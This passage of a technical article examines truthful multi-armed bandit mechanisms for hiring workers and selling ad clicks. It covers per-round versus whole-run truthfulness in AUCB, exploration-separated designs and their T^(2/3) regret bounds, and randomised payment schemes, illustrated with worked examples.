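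All the simulated agents bid their true costs. Gao and colleagues justify this with their truthfulness theorem, so the gains in the table depend on that theorem.

### What the truthfulness theorem covers

According to the theorem, AUCB is truthful "in each round". The proof takes the indexes in round t as given and shows that the selection is monotone and each winner receives its critical price. So, given the records at that point, no agent could have done better in round t with a different bid.

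But the bids helped determine those records, and therefore every index that the proof takes as given. Truthfulness over the whole horizon would mean that no bid earns an agent more total profit over all rounds than a truthful bid. The theorem doesn't show this, yet it is the property that matters to an AUCB agent, because its one bid applies to every round.

Another simulation has the same limitation. Gao and colleagues picked an agent with a cost of about 0.2 and varied its bid in a single round, keeping everything else unchanged. The agent earned about 0.25 with any bid below the critical price of about 0.45 and nothing with a higher bid. This confirms the theorem, but testing the whole run would have required replaying all the rounds with the new bid.

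### Designs that keep bids out of the learning

Xiao and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote the AUCB paper, offer the buyer a choice between two mechanisms. In CMABA, the buyer hires workers in a fixed rotation at the maximum price until it has spent an exploration budget that grows like B^(2/3). It then freezes the indexes, holds one auction, and keeps hiring the winners at the same prices until the money runs out. Bids don't affect what the buyer learns, so a worker's only strategic decision is its bid in that one auction, and the mechanism is truthful over the whole run. Its regret is of order B^(2/3), ignoring logarithms.

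Their adaptive version, ACMABA, hires every worker at least once and then learns in every round, as AUCB does. Its regret bound is logarithmic, but Xiao and colleagues concede "a little loss of truthfulness" and call the mechanism approximately truthful. They give no limit on how much a worker could gain by bidding falsely.

Xiao and colleagues also tested both mechanisms on Chicago taxi records, treating taxis as sensing workers with made-up qualities. CMABA earned at least 45% more than an adapted bandit method that spends half its budget exploring. ACMABA earned only a little more than CMABA. In this test, a buyer who chose ACMABA would have given up full truthfulness for a gain much smaller than the gap between AUCB and the separated method. With a third of the workers hired in each round, both mechanisms paid up to 75% more than the workers' costs. Xiao and colleagues consider this overpayment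 small, but it could matter to a buyer on a tight budget.

The mechanism behind the separated method comes from a 2015 paper by Biswas, Jain and colleagues, *A Truthful Budget Feasible Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Time Critical Tasks*. In their setting, each worker needs some time to finish a task and can't take another until the task's deadline. A worker's quality is the chance of finishing in time. The buyer assigns one worker per round and, as Gao and colleagues describe it, keeps exploration separate from the auction. Biswas and colleagues prove that the mechanism is truthful, individually rational and within budget, with a regret of order B^(2/3) · (N ln(NB))^(1/3). Xiao and colleagues report that the paper also includes a lower bound of order N^(1/3) · B^(2/3) for every truthful mechanism of this kind, an instance of the general limit explained in the next section.

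A buyer may care more about getting each answer right than about total quality. *An Incentive Compatible Multi-Armed-Bandit Crowdsourcing Mechanism with Quality Assurance* (Jain, Gujar and colleagues, 2014) studies a company that puts yes-or-no questions to several experts and wants the cheapest group whose combined answer is, say, 90% reliable. Before each question, the company finds the cheapest group that would meet the target if every expert's quality equaled its upper confidence bound. If the same group would also meet the target at the lower bounds, the company stops learning and uses that group for all the remaining questions. Otherwise, it asks every expert. A later version of the paper appeared as *A quality assuring, cost optimal multi-armed bandit mechanism for expertsourcing*.

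Asking every expert is expensive, so when costs are known, the company can instead add just enough experts to the cheap group to make the answer reliable. Jain and colleagues reject this for experts who set their own prices, because the choice of extra experts ignores their bids and an expert could then get more work by asking for more. If the company hires everyone during learning, the allocation is monotone for every possible run of results. The bids affect when learning stops, but not who works during it. The company can't work out what would have happened without a given expert, so it sets payments using the randomised method of Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins. The resulting mechanism is truthful over the whole run, on average over its own random draws.

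In one simulation by Jain and colleagues, 600 of the 1,100 workers are expensive and only moderately accurate. Asking all 1,100 a question costs about 19,500 units. By their reliability formula, about 16 of the best-value workers could meet the 90% target for roughly 160 units. They therefore add a rule that drops clearly poor workers during the learning phase. The rule keeps the allocation monotone, because a lower bid can only delay a worker's removal, and in the simulation it cut costs sharply within a few rounds.

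In *A Multi-Arm Bandit Approach To Subset Selection Under Constraints*, Deva, Abhishek and Gujar (2021) require only that the average quality of the hired set stay above a threshold, so a cheap, mediocre producer can be worth including alongside good ones. The buyer hires everyone for (3 ln T) / (2ε²) rounds, where ε is a safety margin on the threshold, and then picks sets using upper confidence bounds. With 10,000 rounds and a margin of 0.1, the first phase lasts about 1,400 rounds, and the logarithmic regret bound covers only the rounds after it. Deva and colleagues assume that costs are known and don't prove truthfulness. They mention truthful bidding as a possible extension, but the initial phase alone wouldn't guarantee it, because the buyer keeps learning afterwards from sets that depend on costs.

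In 2020, Shweta Jain and Sujit Gujar studied set hiring for electricity demand response, in which a supplier pays a chosen group of customers to use less power at busy times. Xiao and colleagues discuss an earlier demand-response mechanism that chose one customer per round.

The main designs differ in these ways:

| Design | Hired per round | Do bids affect what the buyer learns? | Truthfulness proved |
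|---|---|---|---|
| AUCB | K | Yes, from round 2 | Within each round |
| ACMABA | K | Yes, after the first hires | Called approximate, with no stated limit |
| CMABA | K | No | Over the whole run |
| Biswas and colleagues | One | No | Over the whole run |
| Jain and colleagues | Everyone, then a fixed group | Only through when learning stops | Over the whole run, on average over the mechanism's draws |
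| Deva and colleagues | Everyone, then a varying group | Costs are known | None |

### Two truthful rounds that do not make a truthful sequence

A small example is enough to show that truthfulness in each round does not carry over to the whole run. A buyer hires one agent in each of two rounds and scores each agent by

estimate + 0.2 / √(past hires) − bid.

Agent A has an estimated quality of 0.60 from one past hire and a cost of 30 cents. Agent B has an estimated quality of 0.70 from four past hires and bids 31 cents. Each agent delivers exactly its estimated quality whenever it works, so the estimates stay fixed and only the bonuses change.

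| | A's score, round 1 | B's score, round 1 | A's score, round 2 | B's score, round 2 | A's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bids 0.30, its cost | 0.500 (hired) | 0.490 | 0.441 | 0.490 (hired) | 0.010 |
| A bids 0.32 | 0.480 | 0.490 (hired) | 0.4800 (hired) | 0.4794 | 0.021 |

If A is honest, it wins round 1 at a critical price of 31 cents and makes one cent. The job also reduces A's bonus from 0.20 to 0.14, so it loses round 2. If A asks for 32 cents in round 1, B gets the job and B's bonus falls instead. A then wins round 2 at about 32.1 cents and makes about twice as much. Given the records at the time, no bid could have improved A's result within either round. A gained because losing round 1 changed the records.

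Ranking by ratio, as AUCB does, doesn't remove the problem. With the same numbers and bonuses, A again makes one cent if it bids honestly, but 1.4 cents if it bids 31.2 cents.

Xiao and colleagues' worked example for ACMABA shows the same effect on an honest worker. Worker 1 wins a place in round 3, its bonus shrinks, and in round 4 it loses the place to a worker who had been idle. Worker 1 would have kept the place with its old bonus.

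Whether an agent gains by bidding too high or too low does depend on whether its estimate is fixed. Suppose A's next result could instead be 0.40 or 0.80, with equal chances. Early work is now worth taking, since a good result raises A's estimate to 0.70 and wins it the second job at 35 cents. If A bids honestly, it makes 3.6 cents on average, more than it would by asking for 32. But an agent with the same record and a true cost of 32 cents would now gain by bidding too low. If it bids 30 cents, it loses a cent on the first job and makes 3.1 cents on the second half the time, for an average of 0.6 cents. An honest bid would bring it less than 0.1 cents. So an agent may want to avoid early work or to accept a loss to get it, depending on how much one result can move its estimate.

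### An honest winner can end up earning almost nothing

These gains are a cent or two, and a buyer might ignore them. Over a long run the incentive can be much larger because of how UCB handles the runner-up.

Suppose the labelling company hires one firm per round for 10,000 rounds and ranks firms by their UCB1 upper confidence bound minus their bid. A strong firm has a quality of 0.90 and a cost of 30 cents. Its only rival has a quality of 0.60 and bids 25 cents. If the company knew both qualities, it would pay the strong firm 0.90 − 0.35 = 55 cents per job, giving the firm a profit of 25 cents.

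The price is much lower while the company is learning. Each job the strong firm gets reduces its own bonus but not the rival's, until the rival's score catches up and the rival gets a job. The rival's score then drops slightly and the cycle repeats. The rival's score therefore stays just below the strong firm's nearly all the time, much as the bounds of firms B, C and D stayed close together in the four-firm example. The critical price depends on that narrow gap, so after the first few rounds the strong firm is paid barely more than its bid, whatever it bids.

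A firm in this position has the same reason to exaggerate as a firm that receives exactly what it asks for. The approximate results, ignoring the luck of individual labels, are:

| Strong firm's bid | Jobs out of 10,000 | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, its cost | 9,800 | under $100 |
| 0.45 | 9,100 | $1,370 |
| 0.50 | 8,100 | $1,620 |
| 0.55 | 5,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.60 | 1,900 | $580 |

Although the auction in each of the 10,000 rounds is truthful, the firm earns at least 16 times as much by bidding 50 cents as by bidding honestly. That bid also sends about 1,700 more jobs to the weaker firm, where each job creates 25 cents less value after cost, for a total loss of about $430.

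### Why the approach may still work in practice

Defenders can answer that some real bidders are short-sighted and won't behave like this. A person who sells a few phone readings on one afternoon has no later rounds to plan for, so only truthfulness in each round matters. This answer is weaker for agents who stay. The buyer can learn an agent's quality only by hiring it repeatedly, so the agents it learns most about are also the ones with the most future rounds to consider. In AUCB, even a short-sighted agent has to choose one price for the whole run.

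A better answer is that each agent may have many close competitors. When the company hires ten firms out of 100, the scores near tenth place are close together. A winner's pay then settles near the level set by the tenth-best score, and the most profitable lie could raise it to about the level set by the eleventh-best. If the true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.50, those levels are half a cent apart. Lying would therefore gain a firm at most about $50 over 10,000 rounds, and the firm would risk falling out of the top ten. The strong firm in the previous example gained so much because its only rival was far behind. AUCB is therefore safer with many similar workers than with a few providers of very different quality.

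Agents may also be unable to see the estimates. In the two-round example, A gains only if it asks for between 31 and about 32.1 cents, and at 33 cents it gets no work. It could hardly find that range without knowing B's record and bid. Hiding the estimates protects the buyer less in the long-run example, where every bid in the table that exceeds the firm's cost earns it several times as much as an honest bid, so the firm needs only a rough idea of how far ahead it is.

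Jain, Ghalme and colleagues (2016), in *A Deterministic MAB Mechanism for Crowdsourcing with Logarithmic Regret and Immediate Payments*, propose a related mechanism, CrowdUCB, which gives a worker a block of tasks and pays as soon as the block is done. They prove that it is truthful for every run of results if the workers don't know their own qualities and update their beliefs in step with the buyer. For workers who do know their own qualities, they prove only approximate truthfulness, meaning that the possible gain from a false bid grows more slowly than the number of tasks. These results don't carry over to AUCB, which has different rules. In the two-round example, A can profit from a false bid without private knowledge of its quality, because the buyer's estimate of 0.60 is correct.

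## The view that exploration must ignore the bids

CMABA and the mechanism of Biswas and colleagues keep bids out of the learning, and as a result their regret is of order B^(2/3). Babaioff and colleagues prove that, for a large class of mechanisms, better design can't avoid this regret. If a buyer wants honest bidding to be every agent's best policy however the outcomes turn out, it can learn only from rounds that it allocates without looking at the bids.

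### Selling clicks and buying labels

Their setting is a website with space for one advertisement. Each advertiser has a private value per click and reports a value once, at the start. In each of T rounds, the site shows one advertisement and sees whether the visitor clicks on it, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on any of the others. An advertisement's click rate corresponds to a firm's quality. Regret is the loss in the total value of clicks, and it excludes payments because the site receives whatever an advertiser pays.

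A buyer of labels pays the bidders, so labelling firms compete by asking for less, whereas advertisers compete by bidding more. The problem of missing information is the same in both cases, and a small hiring example can show it.

### A payment that nobody can work out

Suppose a company needs one label in each of two rounds and can choose between firms A and B. B asks for 50 cents. The company gives the first job to the cheaper firm. If that is A, A also gets the second job. If it is B, B gets the second job if its first label was right. If the label was wrong, the second job goes to A, provided A asked for no more than 80 cents.

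A asks for 49 cents and does both jobs. By the long-run formula, its payment depends on how much work it would have had at higher prices, and that depends on how B would have labelled the first photograph:

| | B would have been wrong | B would have been right |
|---|---|---|
| A's jobs at a price below 50 cents | 2 | 2 |
| A's jobs at a price from 50 to 80 cents | 1 | 0 |
| Correct payment to A for a bid of 49 cents | $1.30 | $1.00 |

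B never saw that photograph, so the company doesn't know which column applies. Suppose it always pays $1.00 for the two jobs. If A's cost is 49 cents per job, it earns 2 cents by being honest. But if B would have been wrong, A could have made 31 cents by asking for 60 and doing only the second job, at its critical price of 80 cents. If the company always pays $1.30 instead, and B would have been right, a firm with a cost of 60 cents gets no work by being honest but makes 10 cents by asking for 49. No payment in between works either, because anything below $1.29 still lets A gain by asking for 60 cents when B would have been wrong, and anything above $1.02 lets a firm with a cost of 51 cents gain by asking for less when B would have been right.

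This problem affected a learning auction for advertisements that Rica Gonen and Elan Pavlov published in 2007 and believed to be truthful. Devanur and Kakade point out in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions* (2009) that only one set of prices would make its allocation truthful, and that those prices depend on clicks the auction never observes. Even without learning over time, errors in estimated click rates can break the truthfulness of the standard prices in pay-per-click auctions, according to *Single-Call Mechanisms* (2010).

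### Why a round cannot both use the bids and teach the buyer

The general result is easier to state using a table with a row for each agent and a column for each round. Each cell records whether that agent would succeed if it got that round. The buyer sees one cell per column.

For a given table, a round is influential if, for some bids, a different result in that round would change who gets a later round. Round 1 of the example is influential because, when A asks for 60 cents, B's first label determines who does the second job.

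An allocation rule is pointwise monotone if an agent that gets a round would still get that round after a more competitive bid, whatever the table contains. This is stricter than Myerson's condition, which concerns only the total amount of work. The two-round UCB auction in the previous section is not pointwise monotone, because Firm A got the second job when it asked for 32 cents but not when it asked for 30, although it did one job either way.

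A rule is exploration-separated if, for every table, the bids don't affect who gets an influential round. The rule in the example isn't exploration-separated, since it gives round 1 to the cheaper firm.

For two agents, Babaioff and colleagues prove that a rule can be made truthful by some choice of payments if and only if it is pointwise monotone and exploration-separated. The theorem has these conditions:

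- The rule is deterministic, so it makes no random draws of its own.
- It is scale-free, which means that multiplying every bid by the same number changes nothing.
- Truthful means truthful for every possible table of outcomes, not just on average.
- An advertiser with no value for clicks pays nothing, and a technical condition excludes rules that behave differently at a single exact bid.

The site may delay all payments until the last round, and it may aim to maximise revenue, total value or anything else.

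The proof works like the example. Suppose that some influential round depends on the bids. At certain bids B gets the round, and B's result determines whether A gets a later one. Because only the ratio of the two bids matters, A could take the round from B by bidding competitively enough. The buyer would then not see B's result. But A's payment has to reflect the work A would have received at less competitive bids, including the later round that depended on B's result. Pointwise monotonicity ensures that a success by B can't help A at some of those bids and hurt it at others, so the effects can't cancel out. The correct payment therefore depends on a cell of the table that the buyer hasn't seen.

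The proof that truthful rules must be pointwise monotone relies on a step about advertising. If an advertiser could lose a round by bidding more, its payment would depend on whether that round's visitor would have clicked. This step doesn't carry over directly to hiring, because a labelling firm bears the same cost whether its label is right or wrong.

Two other conditions of Babaioff and colleagues' regret bound may not hold for buyers. The first is that the rule for choosing agents is scale-free. Ranking firms by quality per dollar, as AUCB does, meets this condition, but ranking them by quality minus price does not. Babaioff and colleagues extend the bound to rules that aren't scale-free only if agents' values can be large enough, and a buyer of labels has a natural upper limit on what it will pay. The second condition is that the website in their model must show an advertisement in every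 round, while a buyer may hire nobody. They list the version without this requirement as an open problem. The best sign that buyers face the same limit is a lower bound for hiring one worker at a time, which Xiao and colleagues say Biswas and colleagues proved.

With three or more agents, truthfulness requires only a weaker separation. If a round's result affects which later rounds an agent gets, that agent must not be able to change who gets the earlier round by bidding more competitively, though other agents may be able to. Babaioff and colleagues recover full separation by assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that a change in one agent's bid can't move a round from a second agent to a third. Learning rules can easily break this condition. If A changes its bid and takes an early job from B, the buyer may never find out that B is good and may give a later job to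 C instead.

Adding a dummy agent that always fails and reusing the two-agent result doesn't avoid the assumption, because the site has to give the dummy's rounds to real advertisers, which can change their incentives. Whether a truthful rule for three or more agents could learn faster by violating the condition was still an open question in the 2013 version of the paper.

### What the separation costs

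The opening section derived a regret of about T^(2/3) for two firms and a fixed trial. If n agents share M trial rounds equally, each has M/n results, and the same reasoning gives a total loss of roughly

M + T · √(n/M).

The two terms are equal when M = n^(1/3) · T^(2/3), so the regret is of that order too, ignoring logarithms.

Babaioff and colleagues prove that no exploration-separated rule can do better than this in the worst case. Suppose every agent succeeds half the time, except perhaps one whose success rate is higher by ε = (n/T)^(1/3). To detect the difference, the buyer needs about 1/ε² results from each agent, or n^(1/3) · T^(2/3) in total, and can use only results from rounds that ignore the bids. If the buyer explores much less, it may miss the better agent and lose about εT, which is also n^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

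If it does explore that much, it performs badly in a different case. Suppose all the agents are equally good, but one advertiser values a click twice as highly as the rest. Each exploration round that goes to anyone else wastes half the value the site could have had. An ordinary bandit algorithm would take the high bid into account and soon stop wasting rounds. An exploration-separated rule has to continue, because it is not allowed to use the bids to choose whom to explore.

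For 100 agents and one hire per round, the orders of magnitude without constants or logarithms are:

| Rounds | Ordinary bandit, √(nT) | Exploration-separated, n^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,150 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 46,400 | 4.6 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

The ratio is (T/n)^(1/6), which doubles only when the number of rounds rises 64-fold. Over the 10,000 rounds the labelling company plans, constants could matter as much as the difference in rates.

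The gap is much wider when one agent is clearly the best. If its lead over the next best is δ, an ordinary bandit algorithm's regret is of order n log T / δ. An exploration-separated rule whose worst-case regret grows like T^(2/3) has a regret of nearly δ · T^(2/3) even in these easy cases. Over a million rounds, log T is about 14 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. A buyer that expects easy cases could explore less, but it would then do worse in hard ones. For example, reducing its regret in easy cases to around √T would raise its worst-case regret to at least about T^(3/4).

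Devanur and Kakade independently reached the same rate by looking at revenue. They compared the site's income with that of a second-price auction that knows every click rate from the start. A truthful auction falls short by about T^(2/3), while a bandit algorithm falls short by about √T if advertisers pay what a click is worth to them. They call the extra factor of T^(1/6) the "price of truthfulness".

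Their proof for two advertisers divides the rounds into those that an advertiser could win by bidding enough and those that it couldn't win with any bid. In the first kind, the rival's clicks can't affect the advertiser's later rounds. In the second kind, the site can't charge anyone. So no round can bring in both money and useful information.

The bound holds even if the auction is untruthful for a small share of possible click sequences, so requiring truthfulness under every sequence isn't what makes learning slow. Like Babaioff and colleagues, Devanur and Kakade assume that the rule is scale-free and that the site fills every round. They prove nothing about how the loss grows with the number of advertisers, but they conjecture that their upper bound of n^(1/3) · T^(2/3) is the best possible.

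### Explore, freeze the estimates, then hold the auction

A very simple mechanism achieves this rate, apart from logarithms. Babaioff and colleagues call it "naive", and Devanur and Kakade use nearly the same one:

1. The site shows every advertisement equally often for a number of rounds that it fixed in advance. It ignores the bids and charges nothing.
2. It multiplies each advertiser's clicks in the trial by its bid.
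3. The advertiser with the highest product gets all the remaining rounds. For each click it pays the runner-up's product divided by its own number of clicks in the trial.

Suppose A had 20 clicks in the trial and bids $2.00, while B had 30 clicks and bids $1.00. Multiplying clicks by bids gives 40 for A and 30 for B, so A wins and pays 30/20 = $1.50 per click. A's own bid doesn't affect this price. Because the bids didn't affect the trial either, the whole run amounts to one second-price auction with the click counts as fixed weights. The weights may be wrong, and then the site shows the wrong advertisement for the rest of the run, but the advertisers still have no reason to lie.

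Once the auction starts, the site has to ignore everything it observes from then on. Even if A's click rate over the next 9,000 rounds is half what the trial suggested, A keeps the space. Acting on those clicks would make the later rounds influential, and A won those rounds because of its bid.

*Truthful Learning Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions with Externalities* (Gatti, Lazaric and colleagues, 2014) explains why the trial has to be free. Advertisers who know their own click rates better than the site does could manipulate any charge that depended on the bids. They could not manipulate a fixed charge, but an advertiser with a low value per click might then lose money by taking part.

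The labelling company would therefore have to pay the highest possible cost, one dollar, for every trial label, as under CMABA. A firm that is right 70% of the time delivers 70 cents of value per label, so the company loses 30 cents on each one, plus whatever it would have earned by using a better firm.

Devanur and Kakade consider the risk that advertisers will bid only during the free rounds, and suggest choosing those rounds at random. This would help less when the buyer pays for the trial, because a firm with a cost of 90 cents per label makes 10 cents on every trial label even if it cannot win the later auction. A generous trial may therefore attract firms the buyer would not want to keep.

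### Why anyone would accept the cost

This mechanism learns more slowly, but it makes honest bidding much simpler for the agents. An agent doesn't need to estimate its own success rate or anyone else's, and its attitude to risk doesn't matter, because however the run turns out, no other bid would have earned it more than its honest one. Babaioff and colleagues add that honest bidding remains the best policy even if click rates change over time, although the regret bound assumes that they don't.

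Guarantees that average over outcomes are weaker, partly because agents may be able to influence those outcomes. Gatti and colleagues note that an advertiser could use software to generate clicks. A labelling firm could likewise take more care over some photographs than others. Babaioff and colleagues also have doubts about approximate truthfulness, since an agent that expects others to lie may gain more by lying itself. They accept that it is good enough when agents will lie only for a significant gain.

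*Online Learning in Contextual Second-Price Pay-Per-Click Auctions* (2023) rejects the whole approach as impractical for a site whose visitors search for different things in each round. The site may learn little from an initial trial about later searches, so freezing the estimates makes no sense. The paper therefore requires truthfulness only within each round. It argues that it isn't reasonable to require truthfulness over the whole run, because bidders can't control what visitors search for.

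The point about changing tasks is good, and it applies to any buyer whose future jobs will differ from today's. The argument about control is weaker, because agents in the previous section's examples gained by changing which results the buyer saw, without needing any control over the tasks.

Padmanabhan, Bhat and colleagues (2017), in *A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret*, object instead that the lower-bound proof relies on unrealistic cases, in which the agents' qualities get closer together as T grows. They let the buyer choose a difference Δ too small to matter, and count no loss when it hires an agent within Δ of the best. Their mechanism, Δ-UCB, explores for 8n · log T / Δ² free rounds (if no value per click exceeds 1), then freezes its estimates and holds the auction. It is truthful for every sequence of outcomes, and its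 regret by this measure grows only like log T.

This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the measure leaves out part of the loss. The buyer can use an agent slightly less than Δ worse than the best for the rest of the run, and the measure won't count the resulting loss of up to ΔT. If the buyer reduces Δ until this uncounted loss matches the loss from the trial, both are about n^(1/3) · T^(2/3) again.

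The trial can also be very long. With three agents and a Δ of 0.2, it takes about 5,500 of 10,000 rounds. With 100 agents and a Δ of 0.1, it would take about 737,000 rounds. Δ-UCB is useful to a buyer who has few agents, many rounds and good reason to believe that the best agent is well ahead.

### From one hire to a set

All these lower bounds are for choosing one agent per round. Babaioff and colleagues expected the intuition to apply to richer models, but in 2013 they still considered exact results for several advertising slots an open problem. They also expected the answer to depend on how an advertisement's click rates relate across slots.

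*Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions* (Das Sarma, Gujar and Narahari, 2010) found that if the click rates in different slots are unrestricted, a deterministic truthful rule may use an advertiser's bid to decide whether to show its advertisement, but not where. To charge an advertiser correctly for a better slot, the site would need to know whether the same visitor would have clicked on the advertisement in the worse one.

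That restriction can be very expensive. Suppose visitors click on A's advertisement 50% of the time in the top slot and 30% in the lower one, and on B's 40% and 10% of the time:

| | A on top | B on top |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both value a click at $1 | $0.60 | $0.70 |
| A values a click at $2, B at $1 | $1.10 | $1.00 |

The better order depends on what the advertisers bid, but a truthful rule can't use the bids to choose the order. The site loses ten cents per round in one of the two cases whichever order it uses, so its worst-case regret grows in proportion to T. Das Sarma and colleagues make the general argument for two slots and three advertisers. When a click rate is the advertisement's quality multiplied by a factor for the slot, they find regret of around T^(2/3), but only in simulations.

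The labelling company doesn't have this problem, because a firm does the same job whatever its position in the set of ten. A buyer that hired teams with separate roles, such as a writer and a checker, might have this problem if an agent could be good at one role and poor at the other.

The mechanism closest to hiring a set is one by Gatti and colleagues for a site that knows how likely visitors are to look at each advertising slot. If visitors looked at every slot, the site would have the same learning problem as the labelling company. The site shows K advertisements at a time in a fixed rotation, then stops updating its estimates and auctions all K slots in every remaining round.

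Each trial round now gives K results instead of one. After M rounds each agent has MK/n results, so its estimate is off by about √(n/MK). Up to K errors of that size can add up in every later round, and a trial round can cost up to K. The total is roughly

KM + KT · √(n/MK),

and the two terms are equal when M = (n/K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). The regret is then of order K^(2/3) · n^(1/3) · T^(2/3), which agrees with the bound that Gatti and colleagues prove.

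With 100 firms and 10,000 rounds, hiring ten firms at a time instead of one shortens the trial from about 2,150 rounds to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each firm does 100 trial jobs instead of about 22. But a combinatorial bandit that ignores incentives benefits even more from the extra results. Its regret is of order √(nKT), or about 3,200, while the truthful mechanism's is about 10,000. The truthful mechanism's regret is thus about 3.2 times as large, compared with 2.2 times for single hires.

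None of these papers shows that a truthful buyer of sets must lose that much. Devanur and Kakade regard it as obvious that their lower bound also applies to several advertising slots. It does if the model includes the case where visitors never look beyond the first slot, because that case is the single-slot problem. This argument doesn't work for a hired set, where every place counts equally. The underlying difficulty remains, because the buyer still sees nothing from the agents it turns away. But a proof would have to account for the many ways one bid can change the rest of the set, and even the proof for single hires required an extra assumption when there were more than two agents.

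The regret also depends on which kind of truthfulness the buyer demands. Gatti and colleagues consider a site that knows the quality of every advertisement but not how visible each slot is. The site can still find the best order by ranking the advertisements by quality times bid, and only the payments depend on the slots' visibility. They prove that any mechanism that is truthful for every run of clicks has regret proportional to T, whereas one that is truthful on average over the clicks has no regret.

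Gatti and colleagues could not say whether a similar relaxation would help when the qualities are unknown. For a single slot, randomised payments are known to bring the loss in total value back down to about √T. They tried several ways of extending the algorithms behind that result to more than one slot, but none produced a monotone allocation.

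## The view that randomising the bids restores fast learning

The T^(2/3) lower bound applies to deterministic mechanisms that are truthful for every sequence of outcomes, and to any random choice among them. In 2010, Babaioff and colleagues showed that a buyer can avoid this bound by requiring truthfulness only in expectation over the mechanism's random draws. Their method takes a monotone learning rule, changes a few bids at random before the rule runs, and computes the payments from that single run. The buyer can then use the bids while it learns and keep regret to about √T.

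### A lottery in place of the missing results

A truthful payment covers a firm's bid for each job it does and adds a reward that depends on the work it would have got at every higher price. The company can't see that work, but it can estimate the reward from one random price. If w(u) is the number of jobs the firm gets at price u, then

∫ w(u) du = (1 − b) · E[w(U)],

where the integral runs from the bid b up to 1, the highest possible cost, and U is a random price spread evenly over the same range. The left side is the area under a curve, and the right side is its width times its average height.

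Earlier mechanisms used this identity too, but they had to run the allocation once more for each agent. A company that hires real firms gets only one run, so Babaioff and colleagues put the random price into the run itself. They describe the method mainly for advertisers. For sellers whose costs are at most 1, the mirror image is:

1. Each firm names its price b.
2. With probability 1 − μ, the company leaves that price alone. With the small probability μ, it replaces the price with a random one between b and 1.
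3. The company runs its learning rule on these prices for all T rounds.
4. It pays each firm b for every job done. If it replaced the firm's price, it adds a bonus of (1 − b)/μ per job.

Suppose μ is 0.01, and a firm with a cost of 20 cents would get a single job at any price up to 50 cents. If it bids honestly, then in 99% of cases it does the job for 20 cents and makes no profit. In the other 1%, the company draws a new price between 20 cents and a dollar. If the new price is above 50 cents, the firm gets no job and no money. If it is lower, as in 37.5% of draws, the firm does the job and receives its 20 cents plus a bonus of $0.80/0.01 = $80. The bonus averages 0.01 × 0.375 × $80 = 30 cents, the same profit that a critical payment of 50 cents would have given the firm.

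The company only counts the jobs that the firm did, so it doesn't have to know that the critical price was 50 cents. The method therefore works for any monotone rule, however complicated. An honest firm never loses money, because it receives at least its cost for each job.

These four steps still contain a small error. Replacing bids changes how much work each firm can expect, so the correct reward now depends on the altered rule, but the bonus still matches the original rule. In the example, the firm would make 30.1 cents on average by bidding zero, slightly more than the 30.0 cents from bidding honestly. Correcting the bonus by changing how the company draws prices would alter the rule again.

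Babaioff and colleagues solve this by repeating step 2 on the new price. The company treats the drawn price as if the firm had bid it, so it usually keeps that price but with probability μ draws another from the range above it. After a first draw of 45 cents, the firm can then expect exactly as much work as a firm that bid 45 cents, and the identity holds for the altered rule. The firm now makes 29.76 cents by bidding honestly and 29.75 cents by bidding zero.

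### What the rare payments cost

This mechanism almost always pays firms what they ask, so their whole profit comes from the lottery. The opening section described a firm with a cost of 40 cents per job that would get 6,000 jobs at any price up to 50 cents and 2,000 at prices between 50 and 60 cents. Its truthful payment was $3,200, including $800 of profit. With μ at 0.01, it receives $2,400 in 99 runs out of 100, which just covers its costs. In the other run, it gets a bonus of $60 per job, which totals $360,000 if the draw is below 50 cents, $120,000 if it is between 50 and 60 cents, and nothing if it is higher. The firm's average profit is still about $800, but it has only about one chance in 300 of making any profit.

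A larger μ would make the lottery less extreme, but the company would then use the wrong prices more often. The chance that it changes at least one of n bids is at most nμ, and a changed bid could at worst waste the whole run. If the company hires one firm per round for jobs worth up to a dollar, the changed bids therefore add at most nμT to its regret. To keep this below √T, μ has to be about 1/(n√T), and the bonus per job becomes (1 − b) · n√T. For 100 firms and 10,000 rounds, the figures are:

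| μ | Most that changed bids can add to regret | Bonus per job for a firm with a cost of 20 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $80 |
| 0.001 | $1,000 | $800 |
| 0.0001 | $100 | $8,000 |

Babaioff and colleagues set μ to 1/T, the value in the last row of the table. If the company changed a firm's bid and the firm still did 5,000 jobs, the company would owe it $40 million in bonuses, although the whole run is worth at most $10,000. They suggest that an auctioneer who runs many independent auctions can average out such payments, but a company with a single labelling programme can't do this.

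Christopher Wilkens and Balasubramanian Sivan prove in *Single-Call Mechanisms* that no other way of changing the bids does better in the worst case. If the buyer requires a certain chance, above about 37%, that all the bids stay unchanged, the method above has the smallest variance in payments and the smallest maximum payment, both relative to the bids, of any method that works for every monotone rule. The buyer learns what happens at worse bids only when it uses them, so if it rarely uses them, the payments on those occasions must be very large. With 100 firms and a 99% chance of leaving every bid unchanged, each firm's bid has about a one in 10,000 chance of being changed.

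Their result also holds if the buyer instead sets a minimum for the total value it keeps. But the worst case in that proof is an unusual rule that gives nobody any work if even one bid gets worse. A company that looks for the best firm does much better, since raising the price of a firm that would have lost anyway does little harm. For advertisers, Babaioff and colleagues prove that if the original rule always finds the best allocation, the altered one keeps at least 1 − μ/(2 − μ) of the value, however many bidders there are.

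The same argument limits the extra regret to about μT/2 for a learning rule that hires one firm per round. The company could then set μ to 0.02 and add only about $100 to its regret over 10,000 rounds. The bonus for the 20-cent firm would fall from $8,000 per job to $40, but 5,000 jobs would still bring the firm $200,000, or 20 times the value of the whole run. Babaioff and colleagues conjecture that bandit mechanisms can't improve on the trade-off their method offers, but they leave the question open. They also ask how much value a website would have to give up if it could never pay rebates to advertisers.

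### Ordinary learning rules can reward a higher price

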